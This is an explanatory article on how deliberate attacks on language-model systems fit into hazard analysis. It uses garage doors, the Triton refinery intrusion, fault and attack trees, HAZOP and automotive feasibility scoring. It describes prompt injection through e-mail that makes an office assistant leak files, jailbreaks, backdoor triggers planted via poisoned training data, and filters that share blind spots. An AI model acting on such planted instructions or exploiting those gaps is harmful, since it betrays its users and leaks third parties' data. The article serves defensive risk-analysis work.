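# Modelling deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, in the hazard analysis of AI systems

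## What is a hazard analysis, and where do jailbreaks fit into it?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that deals with harm before it happens. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt people or destroy property, work out what would cause each one, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide on safeguards. They developed the method for physical things like weapons, aircraft and chemical plants, and now also apply it to language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, to carry them out. People can make these models misbehave just by choosing the right words, a weakness most machinery lacks. A user who does this to get round a model's restrictions is carrying out a jailbreak, and an outsider who hides the words in something the model will read is carrying out a prompt injection. These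 deliberate attacks fit awkwardly into hazard analysis, which developed largely around accidental failures such as worn bearings.

### A garage door

The vocabulary of hazard analysis is easiest to learn from a familiar machine, such as an automatic garage door. Between 1982 and the end of 1992, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 54 children, aged two to fourteen, who died after these doors trapped them, according to its *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992), which announced tighter rules for the doors.

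The hazard here is a state of affairs: a child is under an open door, and the door is about to come down. Nothing has happened yet. The trigger is the event that turns this state into an accident, say a parent in the car pressing the remote control. (Safety engineers also say "initiating event". The term in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that military contractors know as MIL-STD-882E, is "causal factor".)

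Safeguards are meant to stop the trigger from harming the child. From 1993, every new opener in the United States had to carry a warning sticker and have either a sensor, such as an "electric eye" that detects an obstruction without touching it, or a wall button that a person must hold down until the door has closed. The Department of Defense ranks measures like these by how well they work. The best is to remove the hazard altogether, for example by using a door without a motor, which can't be closed by remote control. Changes to the design rank next, followed by devices that interrupt the accident, then alarms, and finally labels, procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on labels and training alone for hazards that could kill or maim, so a sticker by itself would not be enough.

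Severity means how bad the accident would be. The military standard has four categories, from negligible, which covers damage under $100,000, up to catastrophic, which covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Likelihood means how probable the accident is, on a scale from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million. Risk combines severity and likelihood. A child's death is catastrophic by definition, so the risk from a garage door never drops below "medium", however rare the accident, unless somebody removes the hazard.

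Likelihood also depends on whether one counts accidents for a single item or for a whole fleet. The accident is extremely improbable in any single garage, but it happened about five times a year across the whole country. Under the standard, an accident that will occur several times across a fleet is "occasional", which raises the risk from medium to high even though the doors are the same. Likewise, if a language model fails in one conversation in a million, most users will never encounter the failure, but a service that handles several million conversations a day will produce it daily.

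### Chance, mistakes and intent

The door may come down on the child by chance, by mistake or because someone deliberately moves it. In a chance failure, a part wears out and a door that should reverse when it hits something keeps going. Engineers call this a random fault, and they can estimate its rate from past failures. Such faults are why CPSC urges owners to test the reversing feature every month. A mistake might be a driver pressing the button without looking, or a child getting hold of the remote.

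Deliberate acts became much easier once manufacturers connected garage doors to the internet. *Nexx Smart Home Device*, a 2023 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes a brand of garage door controller with a login built into the product. Anyone who extracted that login could remotely operate any customer's garage door. The flaw therefore exposed every customer at once, whereas a worn spring endangers one family. The agency knew of no public attack method aimed at the flaw, and the manufacturer had not answered its requests to work on a fix.

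Sorting triggers by cause is useful because a safeguard can work against one cause and do nothing about another. The monthly test catches worn parts. The sticker helps a careful parent but has no effect on a stranger with a stolen login. The electric eye, as long as it works, stops the door no matter who or what sent the signal. Considering attackers also adds hazards to the list. A door that opens by itself at three in the morning is no danger to a child, but it lets a thief into the garage.

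The military standard accommodates attackers less easily. Its word for an accident is "mishap", which the Department of Defense defines as an event resulting in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Read literally, this excludes a stranger closing a door on someone on purpose. Few engineers would apply the definition that literally, and according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to US defence purchasing rules, engineers must assess hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons within the same process. Still, the definition was written with unintentional events in mind.

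The borders between chance, mistake and intent are blurry in practice. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes users who give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, without meaning any harm. Its example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour went badly wrong after users did this. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) analyses more than 200 real AI incidents and treats intent as a spectrum, with a lot of negligence and recklessness in the middle. Its scheme also includes harms that need no trigger. Some developers build a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Other systems work exactly as they should but cause harm because of where someone has deployed them.

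### Two assistants

Two invented systems can carry this vocabulary over to language models.

One is a public chat assistant that anyone can open an account with. It answers in text, including computer code, and cannot act outside the conversation. Its developer wants it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks while staying useful to the many people who defend computers for a living. The hazard is that the assistant is about to give someone working help with breaking into a computer system. The harm would fall on the system's owners and users, who are not in the conversation. Severity could range from a defaced school website to a hospital losing its records.

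The other is an office assistant for a company's employees. It reads their incoming e-mail, opens the company's files, and can send those files to any address. Here the hazard is that the assistant is about to send a confidential file to an outsider. The harm falls on the company and on whoever the file is about. Its severity depends almost entirely on the file; leaking the canteen menu would do little harm. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, reports similar advice from Microsoft to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique that caused it.

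Both hazards can occur by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the chat assistant may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, and the office assistant may attach the wrong one of two similarly named files. Honest mistakes by users can also lead to both hazards. A student might ask the chat assistant for a program to test her own network, then accidentally run it against somebody else's. An employee might tell the office assistant to send the budget to Anna, forgetting that there is also an Anna at a rival firm.

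People who deliberately trigger the chat assistant's hazard usually do so with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes jailbreaks among attacks in which the attacker is the system's primary user and works through ordinary access to the model. Such an attacker needs only an account and some persistence. The victim is usually a third party, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for self-harm is both attacker and victim.

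In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process, so that the model acts for the attacker and not for its user or operator. In the office example, an outsider sends an employee an e-mail asking for certain documents to be forwarded. The assistant reads the message while summarising the inbox and acts on the request as though the employee had made it. The employee is the victim, and may never open the message. A web page or a shared document would work equally well. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" for a user who tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application. Such a user has more in common with a jailbreaker, so the plain term "prompt injection" is best kept for planted instructions. People often confuse the terms. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he keeps seeing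 "prompt injection" used by people who are actually talking about jailbreaking.

The difference matters for the analysis because it changes whom the system must be protected from. The chat assistant's developer has to guard against its own customers, whereas the office assistant's users are on the company's side and the threat comes from outsiders through incoming email. It gets through because a language model takes in its user's request and the contents of the inbox as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that current defences try to impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not inherently make one. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy has authority that the outsider lacks, here the power to open and send company files, and the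 outsider tricks the deputy into using it for him.

Developers and operators protect systems like these with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters, often smaller models, that screen its inputs and outputs. Kumari cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which such filters cut the attack success rate (the share of 10,000 jailbreak prompts that worked) from 86% to 4.4%. Operators also restrict what the model can reach, require a person to approve sensitive actions, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. Many engage red teams, people or programs that attack the system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. On the garage-door ranking, restricting access comes closest to removing the hazard, since an assistant that cannot open the payroll cannot send it to anyone. This works well for the office assistant but is harder for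 the chat assistant, because its dangerous knowledge is largely the same knowledge that makes it useful to defenders.

### Hazard, attack and risk

In a hazard analysis, a jailbreak should be listed as a possible cause of a hazard, not as the hazard itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test that the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026, defines a hazard as a potential source or category of harm, such as violent crime or a privacy violation. It defines an attack as the mechanism someone uses to bring the hazard about, such as disguising a request as role-play, and risk as the likelihood of the hazardous outcome combined with its severity. Its "hazard" is broader than the safety engineer's because it covers a whole class of harm, whereas an engineer would describe a particular state of a particular system. Its "attack"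 corresponds to a deliberate trigger.

The separation is practical as well as tidy. Hazards and attacks vary independently: one jailbreak technique can serve for every kind of harmful request, and one kind of harmful request can go through many techniques. That lets the testers build a grid. They took 24 harmful requests in each of eleven categories, put each one to a model plainly, then put the same request again in jailbreak form and compared the answers. (Across the eight models they tested, unsafe answers went from about 11% to about 19%.)

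The columns need to stay separate because the models sometimes gave harmful help in response to plain requests, with no jailbreak involved. A developer who blocks one jailbreak removes one trigger, but the hazard remains, and another jailbreak or a plain request can still trigger it. An analysis can therefore list the chat assistant's hazards fairly completely without knowing any jailbreaks. This is useful because new ones keep appearing.

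### Putting a probability on a trigger

The difficulty starts with filling in the likelihood column, and explaining why takes two ideas from statistics. The first is the probability distribution, a list of every possible outcome with a probability for each, all adding up to one. For a fair die, the list has six entries of one sixth each. For a thousand garage door openers, to use invented numbers, the distribution might be that on average 990 get through the year without a fault, nine fail once, and one fails repeatedly. Engineers make these lists mostly by counting past failures.

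Counting works when the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, so last year's frequencies still hold next year. Throws of a die are an example. A single door opener isn't quite stationary, because old parts fail more often than new ones. But wear is fairly predictable, and the failure rate across a whole country's openers, which are of all ages, is almost constant. Qi and colleagues make the general point that accidental risks are relatively stable once engineers have identified them, so enough data gives reasonably accurate estimates, apart from occasional surprises.

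Suppose that last month one request in ten thousand got the chat assistant to help with a break-in. This month somebody posts a new jailbreak on a forum, and for two weeks almost everyone who wants such help can get it. Then the developer blocks the technique and the rate collapses until the next jailbreak appears. The process is non-stationary, so last month's rate was a poor guide to what followed. NIST gives the same warning about tests of a model's resistance to attack, which measure its weaknesses at one moment. The results may change when attackers find new methods, when the developer trains the model further, or when the model becomes more capable. Counts of published incidents are not a reliable substitute either. The database that Hoffmann used depends on journalists, so it over-represents harms that make a good story.

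Even if nothing ever changed, a figure drawn from ordinary users would still reflect what ordinary users happen to type. Qi and colleagues write that a route to failure that people hit by accident once in a million tries may work every time for an attacker who controls that route.

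## Why are attacks treated differently from random faults?

"Random" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Engineers quoted and examined its definitions in a 2018 mailing-list thread, *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, but equipment with many parts fails at a predictable rate, which engineers can estimate by counting failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. According to the notes in the standard, systematic failures cannot be accurately predicted.

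A worn spring in a garage door is a random fault. Suppose instead that the opener's software misreads its sensor whenever the temperature falls below minus twenty. Every opener of that model will then fail on the first night that cold, and replacing one with an identical unit won't help. An engineer who counted failures over ten mild winters would have estimated a rate of zero for this fault.

The line between random and other faults isn't perfectly clear. Morgan (2018), one of the engineers in the thread, found the definitions "more than a little mystifying" and brought up stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory, although nothing has worn out. The drilling industry's glossary entry *Random Failure* includes slips by tired or inattentive staff, because the rate of such slips may be predictable.

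### A flaw that somebody chooses to use

Language models have random faults too. The chips they run on can overheat, and some of the resulting errors change a few bits and spread unnoticed, as *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes. Researchers have begun to study how such faults affect models that carry out tasks, for example in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026). An operator can count these errors and replace the chip.

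A jailbreak exploits a weakness that comes from how the developer trained the model, so every copy of the model has it and replacing the server does not help. Removing the weakness requires changing the model or the safeguards around it, which makes it a systematic fault rather than a random one.

A conventional program that has failed once on a particular input will fail every time the same conditions recur (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004, *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*). But a given jailbreak might work on only one try in ten, because a language model's choice of words is partly random. That protects the developer less than it seems to, since someone who makes ten separate tries has a 65% chance of at least one success, and after 22 tries the chance is 90%.

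Whether the weakness does any harm depends on what people type, so the usual rule that failure rates suit only random faults is a bit too strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, and that the timing of the next failure is still uncertain because nobody knows which inputs will turn up. If one request in a million sets off a certain bug, the program will fail about once per million requests for as long as the mix of requests, which engineers call the operational profile, stays the same.

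Attackers change the mix of inputs a system receives. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argue that security never has a fixed operational profile, because attackers get to know a system, drop approaches that have failed and invent new ones. A failure rate that held for ordinary users then stops applying, even though the flaw hasn't changed. The researchers were unsure how far to push this argument, since an unforeseen hostile input looks much like an unforeseen accidental one to the system's owner. They still wanted to describe attacks with probabilities.

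### Four classes

The same 1993 paper sorts failures into four classes, based on whether someone introduced the flaw on purpose and whether someone triggered it on purpose. The two assistants from the previous section can illustrate these classes.

| | Nobody meant to set it off | Somebody set it off on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody meant to create the flaw** | The office assistant confuses two similar file names and sends an outsider the wrong file | A user jailbreaks the chat assistant, or an outsider's e-mail takes over the office assistant |
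| **Somebody created the flaw on purpose** | The developer loosens a filter that was getting in defenders' way, and a student receives working attack code that she didn't ask for | Someone tampers with the training data so that a secret phrase switches off the model's refusals, then types the phrase |

The student's case shows that a deliberate flaw needn't be malicious. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of designers who trade some security for efficiency. Security people call the secret phrase a backdoor, and Qi and colleagues list backdoors among the things an attacker can create by altering a small part of a model's training data.

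Prompt injection counts as a deliberate attack, like a jailbreak, even when the user is an employee innocently asking for a summary of her inbox, because the classification depends on the intent of whoever wrote the e-mail containing the injected instructions.

Reliability theory was developed for accidental flaws that are triggered by accident. Littlewood and colleagues think its methods also work for deliberately introduced flaws, as long as the failures are still triggered by accident. When someone triggers failures on purpose, the methods run into problems, and the first is the unit of measurement. An engineer can say how many times a year a door opener fails, because it is always exposed to wear. A system with a security hole can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it, so the number of breaches per year mostly reflects how popular a target it is. Littlewood and colleagues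 propose measuring the attacker's effort instead of time.

They consider backdoors the hardest case. Nearly all the attacker's effort comes before the system goes into use, and triggering the flaw afterwards takes almost none. A year of trouble-free operation is therefore very weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

### Two filters

Engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard, and they often justify adding a second by multiplying the two failure rates. Suppose the chat assistant has two filters, and each misses one harmful request in 1,000. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both filters will miss one harmful request in a million.

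Littlewood and Strigini multiply the failure probabilities of a pair of programs in this way and warn that claims of independence are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments with several programs written to do the same job, the programs' failures were quite strongly correlated. Combining the programs still helped a lot on average, but far less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

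Their formula shows where the sum goes wrong. Let a(x) be the probability that filter A misses a particular attack x, let b(x) be the same for filter B, and let a and b be the averages over all the attacks that arrive. Assume that for any one attack the two filters do err independently. Then:

P(both miss) = a × b + cov(a(x), b(x))

The last term, the covariance, is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose that both filters always fail on requests in some dialect that neither developer thought of, that one request in 1,000 is in this dialect, and that the filters catch everything else. Each filter still misses one in 1,000, and a × b is still one in a million. But the covariance is 0.000999, so the total is one in 1,000 and the second filter has added nothing. By luck or good planning, B may instead catch everything that A misses, in which case the covariance is slightly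 negative and the total is zero.

The formula so far averages over requests that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses which requests arrive. The relevant quantity is then the largest value of a(x) × b(x) among the requests the attacker can find. In the dialect example that value is 1, because a request in the dialect gets through every time. Qi and colleagues similarly describe security as a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise the worst outcome an attacker can force, whereas a safety engineer would reduce the average loss.

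Even if the two filters fail independently, the one-in-a-million figure is not a reliable guide to attacks, because it can describe two different situations. If each filter failed at random, every request would have the same one-in-a-million chance of passing both, and an attacker would need about a million tries per success. If the filters are instead fixed programs that always give the same verdict on the same text, one request in a million gets past both every time it is sent. An attacker has to find such a request only once, and can then reuse it or post it on a forum.

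An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone guessing a password from a list of n possibilities without repeating any. The first guess has a 1 in n chance of being right. After m failures, the next has a chance of 1 in n − m, whereas past throws of a die don't change the odds of the next throw. The list of failed guesses is also worth money to another attacker.

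A second safeguard can still help, but its value depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that the internet's address system relied on. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. If all the servers share one defect, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the other 12 with hardly any extra work. Two filters built on the same underlying model probably resemble the servers with the shared defect.

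They therefore recommend choosing a second safeguard that is strong against the attacks the first one misses, and testing each one by category of attack. Suppose filter A misses 1% of attacks disguised as fiction and 30% of those in foreign languages, while filter B misses 30% of the first kind and 1% of the second. Each filter alone misses about 15% of an even mix. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both filters, so together they miss at most 1% of either category, whichever one the attacker prefers and whether or not the filters fail independently. This limit no longer holds if an attacker invents a third category, or searches within one of these two for the exact wording that works.

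### Failure analysis without failure rates

Safety engineers have standard methods for laying out how things go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For hardware, they can then attach failure rates and calculate how likely the accident is. When an "and" joins the failures of two safeguards, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000, someone will be tempted to multiply the two rates.

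In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, the software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf argues that these hardware methods are a poor way to assess AI systems. The methods depend on measured rates of random failure, such as the average time between failures. Software failures, she says, are systematic, because they come from design. Measuring them as though they were random is infeasible and, worse, draws attention away from the design problems that cause them. The methods are also applied to individual parts, so they miss failures that arise from the way the parts work together.

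Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because the designers of a model determine how it learns but not what it will learn. Careful engineering gives some confidence in how ordinary software will behave, because people wrote that behaviour into it. The paper's 2026 version keeps this argument.

Prompt injection supports Khlaaf's point about parts. When an outsider's e-mail gets the office assistant to send out the payroll file, the mail reader has read the mail, the model has followed an instruction and the sending function has sent a file. Each part has performed its usual function, so an FMEA that examines one part at a time could miss the accident.

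The usual reply is that the methods are still useful for organising causes without rates attached. Some AI researchers already use these methods, or similar ones, this way. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways that applications built on language models go wrong, from calling the wrong tool to changing behaviour after an update. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness* divides an AI system into eleven layers, with hardware at the bottom, and traces errors from one layer to another, which partly answers the complaint about treating parts in isolation.

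A tree can be informative without numbers. The payroll leaks by this route only if the planted instruction reaches the assistant, the assistant acts on it, and the assistant can both open the payroll and send files to outsiders. Without knowing how often anyone will try, the engineer can see that removing any one of these conditions stops the leak by this route.

Littlewood and Strigini go further and would keep the probabilities. They say that even for hardware, reliability figures are often "just educated guesses". They find the models useful because a comparison such as "design A is safer than design B" can hold over a wide range of guesses, and because writing down an expert's assumptions lets other people challenge them.

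Khlaaf's objection seems to hold for the numbers and for any table that covers only individual parts. It is weaker against a tree drawn as an aid to thinking, and Khlaaf accepts that hardware methods have a place inside a broader assessment of the whole system, such as the US military standard prescribes. But an attack tree is limited by what the people who draw it can imagine, and they can never show that it is complete, as StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) point out in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*.

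### A refinery in 2017

Safety calculations for industrial plants multiply failure probabilities, as in the example of the two filters. One system controls the process, and a separate safety system shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature rises too far. A disaster usually requires both to fail. StJohn-Green and Wetherill, who work in industrial safety and security, point out that the standard calculation assumes that failures are independent and random, that the plant changes little over time, and that the people working with it are honest. In their example, a disgruntled employee who wants to make a storage tank overflow would have to defeat both systems, which they consider relatively simple for someone who knows the instruments and has access to them.

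In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a refinery from outside. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* (2022) summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others installed malware, now known as Triton, on safety equipment made by Schneider Electric. They say the conspirators designed it to let the plant run in an unsafe state while everything appeared normal. No court had tried the case when the department published the summary. A flaw in the malware led the safety system to shut down the refinery twice.

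E&E News, an energy news service, identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and reconstructed events from documents and interviews, many of them anonymous. The first shutdown came on a Saturday in June. Schneider's specialists treated it as an equipment malfunction, tested the unit on site and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. At 7:43 pm on 4 August, the safety equipment tripped again, while the engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong. This time the company looked further, and investigators found the malware in at least six safety controllers. The hackers had first got into the corporate network through a poorly configured firewall. Nobody was hurt, but an investigator said explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide had been possible.

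In the June inspection, the specialists examined the part that had tripped, as they would after a random fault. If the attackers had made no further mistake, the plant might well have recorded the event as a fault in one controller, and it might then have been counted in failure statistics. The equipment's protection against random faults did help. StJohn-Green and Wetherill attribute the discovery to the triple-redundant checks inside the controllers, which caught an error by the attackers. A more careful attacker might not have triggered those checks.

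Before the Triton attack, people in the field were already beginning to say "if it's not secure, it's not safe", as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud reported in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013). Many engineers had assumed that attackers couldn't reach safety systems because these used special hardware or had no connection to the outside world. Bloomfield and colleagues replied that this isolation is often a myth and that the hardware is increasingly ordinary.

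They also noted that an engineer who accounts for attackers can keep the same list of hazards, but must revise the likelihood judgements and recheck whether the barriers are independent. By 2016 the safety standard for process plants required a security assessment. The Triton attack then provided an example of the threat. Even so, StJohn-Green and Wetherill wrote in 2019 that the industry had not fully taken in the message.

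### One discipline or two

People who work on AI disagree about whether to merge AI safety with AI security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want to keep them separate, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. To guard against noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates to detect changes. But an attacker could alter the message and calculate a matching checksum, so guarding against attacks requires a code that depends on a secret key. Because the two problems need different tools and experts, Lin and colleagues fear that using the terms loosely will misdirect money and regulation.

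The analogy is good, but it assumes that people know whether they are dealing with a fault or an attack. At Petro Rabigh, nobody knew for about two months. A safety team that handled only unintended failures would have closed the case in June, and a security team would never have heard of it.

Others would make one field part of the other. Khlaaf treats a threat as a kind of hazard, which makes the study of attacks part of a larger safety assessment. Some security specialists would instead make safety part of security, according to Qi and colleagues, who would themselves keep the two aims distinct and require anyone managing AI risk to address both by name. Otherwise, they argue, one of them gets neglected. For example, a safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded work on defending systems against adversaries. In one 2023 report on a language model,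 Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security".

Treating attacks differently from random faults affects how an analyst records a jailbreak. Critics of jailbreak research say there is no safety problem, because a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb gives naive and impractical advice. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail has still failed, and that this is worth knowing before more capable models depend on it. In a hazard analysis, the analyst records the poor quality of the advice under severity and the guardrail's failure under safeguards, where it will matter more if the severity rises.

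The two aims can also favour different safeguards. A filter that any determined attacker can get round may still prevent a lot of accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues warn that people with a security background may reject such inexpensive measures. They suggest evaluating a safeguard separately with and without an attacker. The same filter would then have one miss rate for students who stray into attack code by mistake and another for criminals looking for it.

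Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), which complicates agreements between governments. American nuclear negotiators have had to spell out the difference because they were often willing to share safety techniques but not security ones. Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings over AI if one country proposes an agreement on "AI safety" and the others only later discover that it was also meant to cover attackers.

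## How is an attack written into a hazard analysis?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to determine a system's hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action", according to the clauses reproduced in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. If an attack is foreseeable, the standard recommends, but does not require, that they also analyse the security threats. According to the same guide, an intruder can undermine a safety analysis by creating a hazard, by making a known hazard far more frequent than the engineers assumed, or by disabling the function that would have caught it.

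The standard lets the engineer choose the method. The usual methods differ in where in the analysis they include the attacker. The office assistant that might send a confidential file to an outsider is a good test case for them.

### One tree, three branches

Engineers call the lowest entries in a fault tree basic events, meaning failures that they don't break down further. An attack tree has the same shape, with the attacker's goal at the top and individual steps at the bottom. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s and security specialists developed attack trees in the 1990s, according to *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 14 ways to analyse safety and security together.

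The simplest way to combine a fault tree and an attack tree is to pick a basic event in the fault tree that somebody might cause on purpose and replace it with the top of the attack tree, as *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) describes. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) has a similar example, in which a drone may crash into a person because a rotor is damaged or because it has lost control of its course. Loss of control may come from a miscalculation or from lost messages, and messages can get lost because someone is flooding the drone with traffic. The attack tree begins below the lost messages, and everything above them is an ordinary fault tree.

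For the office assistant, the top event is that it sends a confidential file to an outsider. Any one of three branches is enough:

- By chance: an employee asks the assistant to send a harmless file to a customer, and it picks a confidential file with a similar name, and nothing stops the message.
- By mistake: an employee asks the assistant to send a confidential file to Anna but selects the Anna at a rival firm, and nothing stops the message.
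- On purpose: an outsider gets instructions in front of the assistant, and the assistant follows them, and it can open a confidential file, and nothing stops the message.

The attack tree is in the deliberate branch. Its first condition divides again, because the instructions could arrive in an e-mail, a web page or a shared document.

Engineers search a fault tree for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. In this tree, every minimal cut set includes the event "Nothing stops the message." A reliable check on outgoing messages would therefore block all three branches, whereas training the model to ignore planted instructions helps only against the deliberate attack.

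A human check, like a filter, needs separate ratings with and without an attacker. An employee who has to approve every message has a fair chance of noticing a wrongly attached file, but an outsider can try to make the request look routine. Kolb and colleagues found a related gap in these simple joined trees, which have no clear way to show that an attack step depends on the state of the system's ordinary parts.

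Fault trees and attack trees also use different calculations for "or", as Kolb and colleagues explain. If a house has three doors with independent 30%, 20% and 10% chances of giving way, the fault-tree value is the chance that at least one gives way, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. In an attack tree, the value of an "or" is normally the highest value below it, here 30%, because a burglar picks the weakest door. That makes sense if the burglar has time for only one door. If he can try all of them, his chance is about 50%, and an outsider attacking an AI system by e-mail can try as often as he likes.

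Later versions add more to the tree. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), for example, puts failures, attacks and defences in a single diagram. The analysis may still need to continue past the top event, because, as Kolb and colleagues note, attackers often cause a fault as a first step towards something else. A leaked staff list, for instance, might be useful mainly for the next attack.

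### How hard is the easiest path?

Carmakers have a standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (published in August 2021), for judging the branches of an attack tree without estimating probabilities. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) summarises the procedure. Engineers list what is worth protecting, such as the messages that operate the brakes. They describe the damage if someone tampers with it (a collision after sudden full braking) and the threat that could cause the damage (forged messages). Then they work out the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each, from "very low" for a path that takes very high effort to "high" for one that takes little. The easiest path determines the feasibility of the threat, which engineers combine with the severity of the damage to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

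The standard allows three ways to rate an attack's feasibility. One is based only on how remotely the attacker can work, and another uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws. The most detailed is based on how long the attack takes and the expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the standard doesn't define the levels exactly, so engineers take the numbers from elsewhere. EVITA, a research project on car security, gives 0 points for an attack that takes up to a day and 19 for one that takes over six months. A layman scores 0, and a team of experts from different fields scores 8. A total below 10 puts the attack in the easiest class, and 25 or more puts it in the hardest.

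On this scale, a malicious e-mail to the office assistant might score 1 for a week's work, 3 for a reasonably skilled writer and 3 for some knowledge of how the company has set up the assistant. Anyone can send an e-mail from an ordinary computer, so access and equipment add no points. The total is 7, which puts the attack in the easiest class. If the company added a check that took specialists from two fields eight months to defeat, the total would be at least 27.

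When an attack takes several steps, EVITA gives the whole path the rating of its hardest step. This is convenient but can understate the total time, since five steps that take a month each get the rating for one month. A feasibility rating also leaves out whether anybody wants to attack. That omission may matter little for a company's payroll, but it means that "high" feasibility can't be treated as a high probability.

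### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. A team of specialists goes through the system part by part and asks what would happen if each part departed from its intended behaviour. The method comes from the chemical industry, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. The team divides the system into nodes, then combines an attribute of each node, such as the flow in a pipe, with short guide words like "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "other than". For "no flow", the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would help.

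The office assistant's nodes might be the inbox, the model, the file store and the outgoing mail. Applying "other than" to the recipient gives the wrong Anna. Applying "more" to the model's actions gives another kind of attack that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions, in which planted instructions make the assistant run up costs with needless work. Applying "as well as" to an incoming message gives an e-mail that contains both news for the employee and instructions for the assistant, which is a prompt injection. A guide word from the chemical industry is therefore enough to find this attack, though a team that has never heard of prompt injection might well record the e-mail as spam and not analyse it further.

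For this reason Bloomfield and colleagues, in their work on industrial systems, add security guide words and bring security specialists and others into the team. Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapt the method to machine learning, using an underwater vehicle that has to find its own dock. They study the vehicle, the process of developing its model and the inside of the model separately, because a team that looks only at the vehicle will see a wrong turn and miss the badly labelled training data behind it. At the development stage they add "attack" as a deviation and list a separate cause and countermeasure for misleading inputs, backdoors and poisoned training data.

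"Attack" seems a weaker guide word than "as well as", because it reminds the team to go through the attacks it already knows, whereas "as well as" can lead the team to one it doesn't. A HAZOP also looks for departures from what the designers intended, which is hard to apply to the assistant. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets the method aside for advanced AI partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear intent. A pipe has a clear intent, but an assistant meant to help with whatever an employee asks barely has one, so it is hard to say when the assistant has departed from it.

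### Commands and feedback

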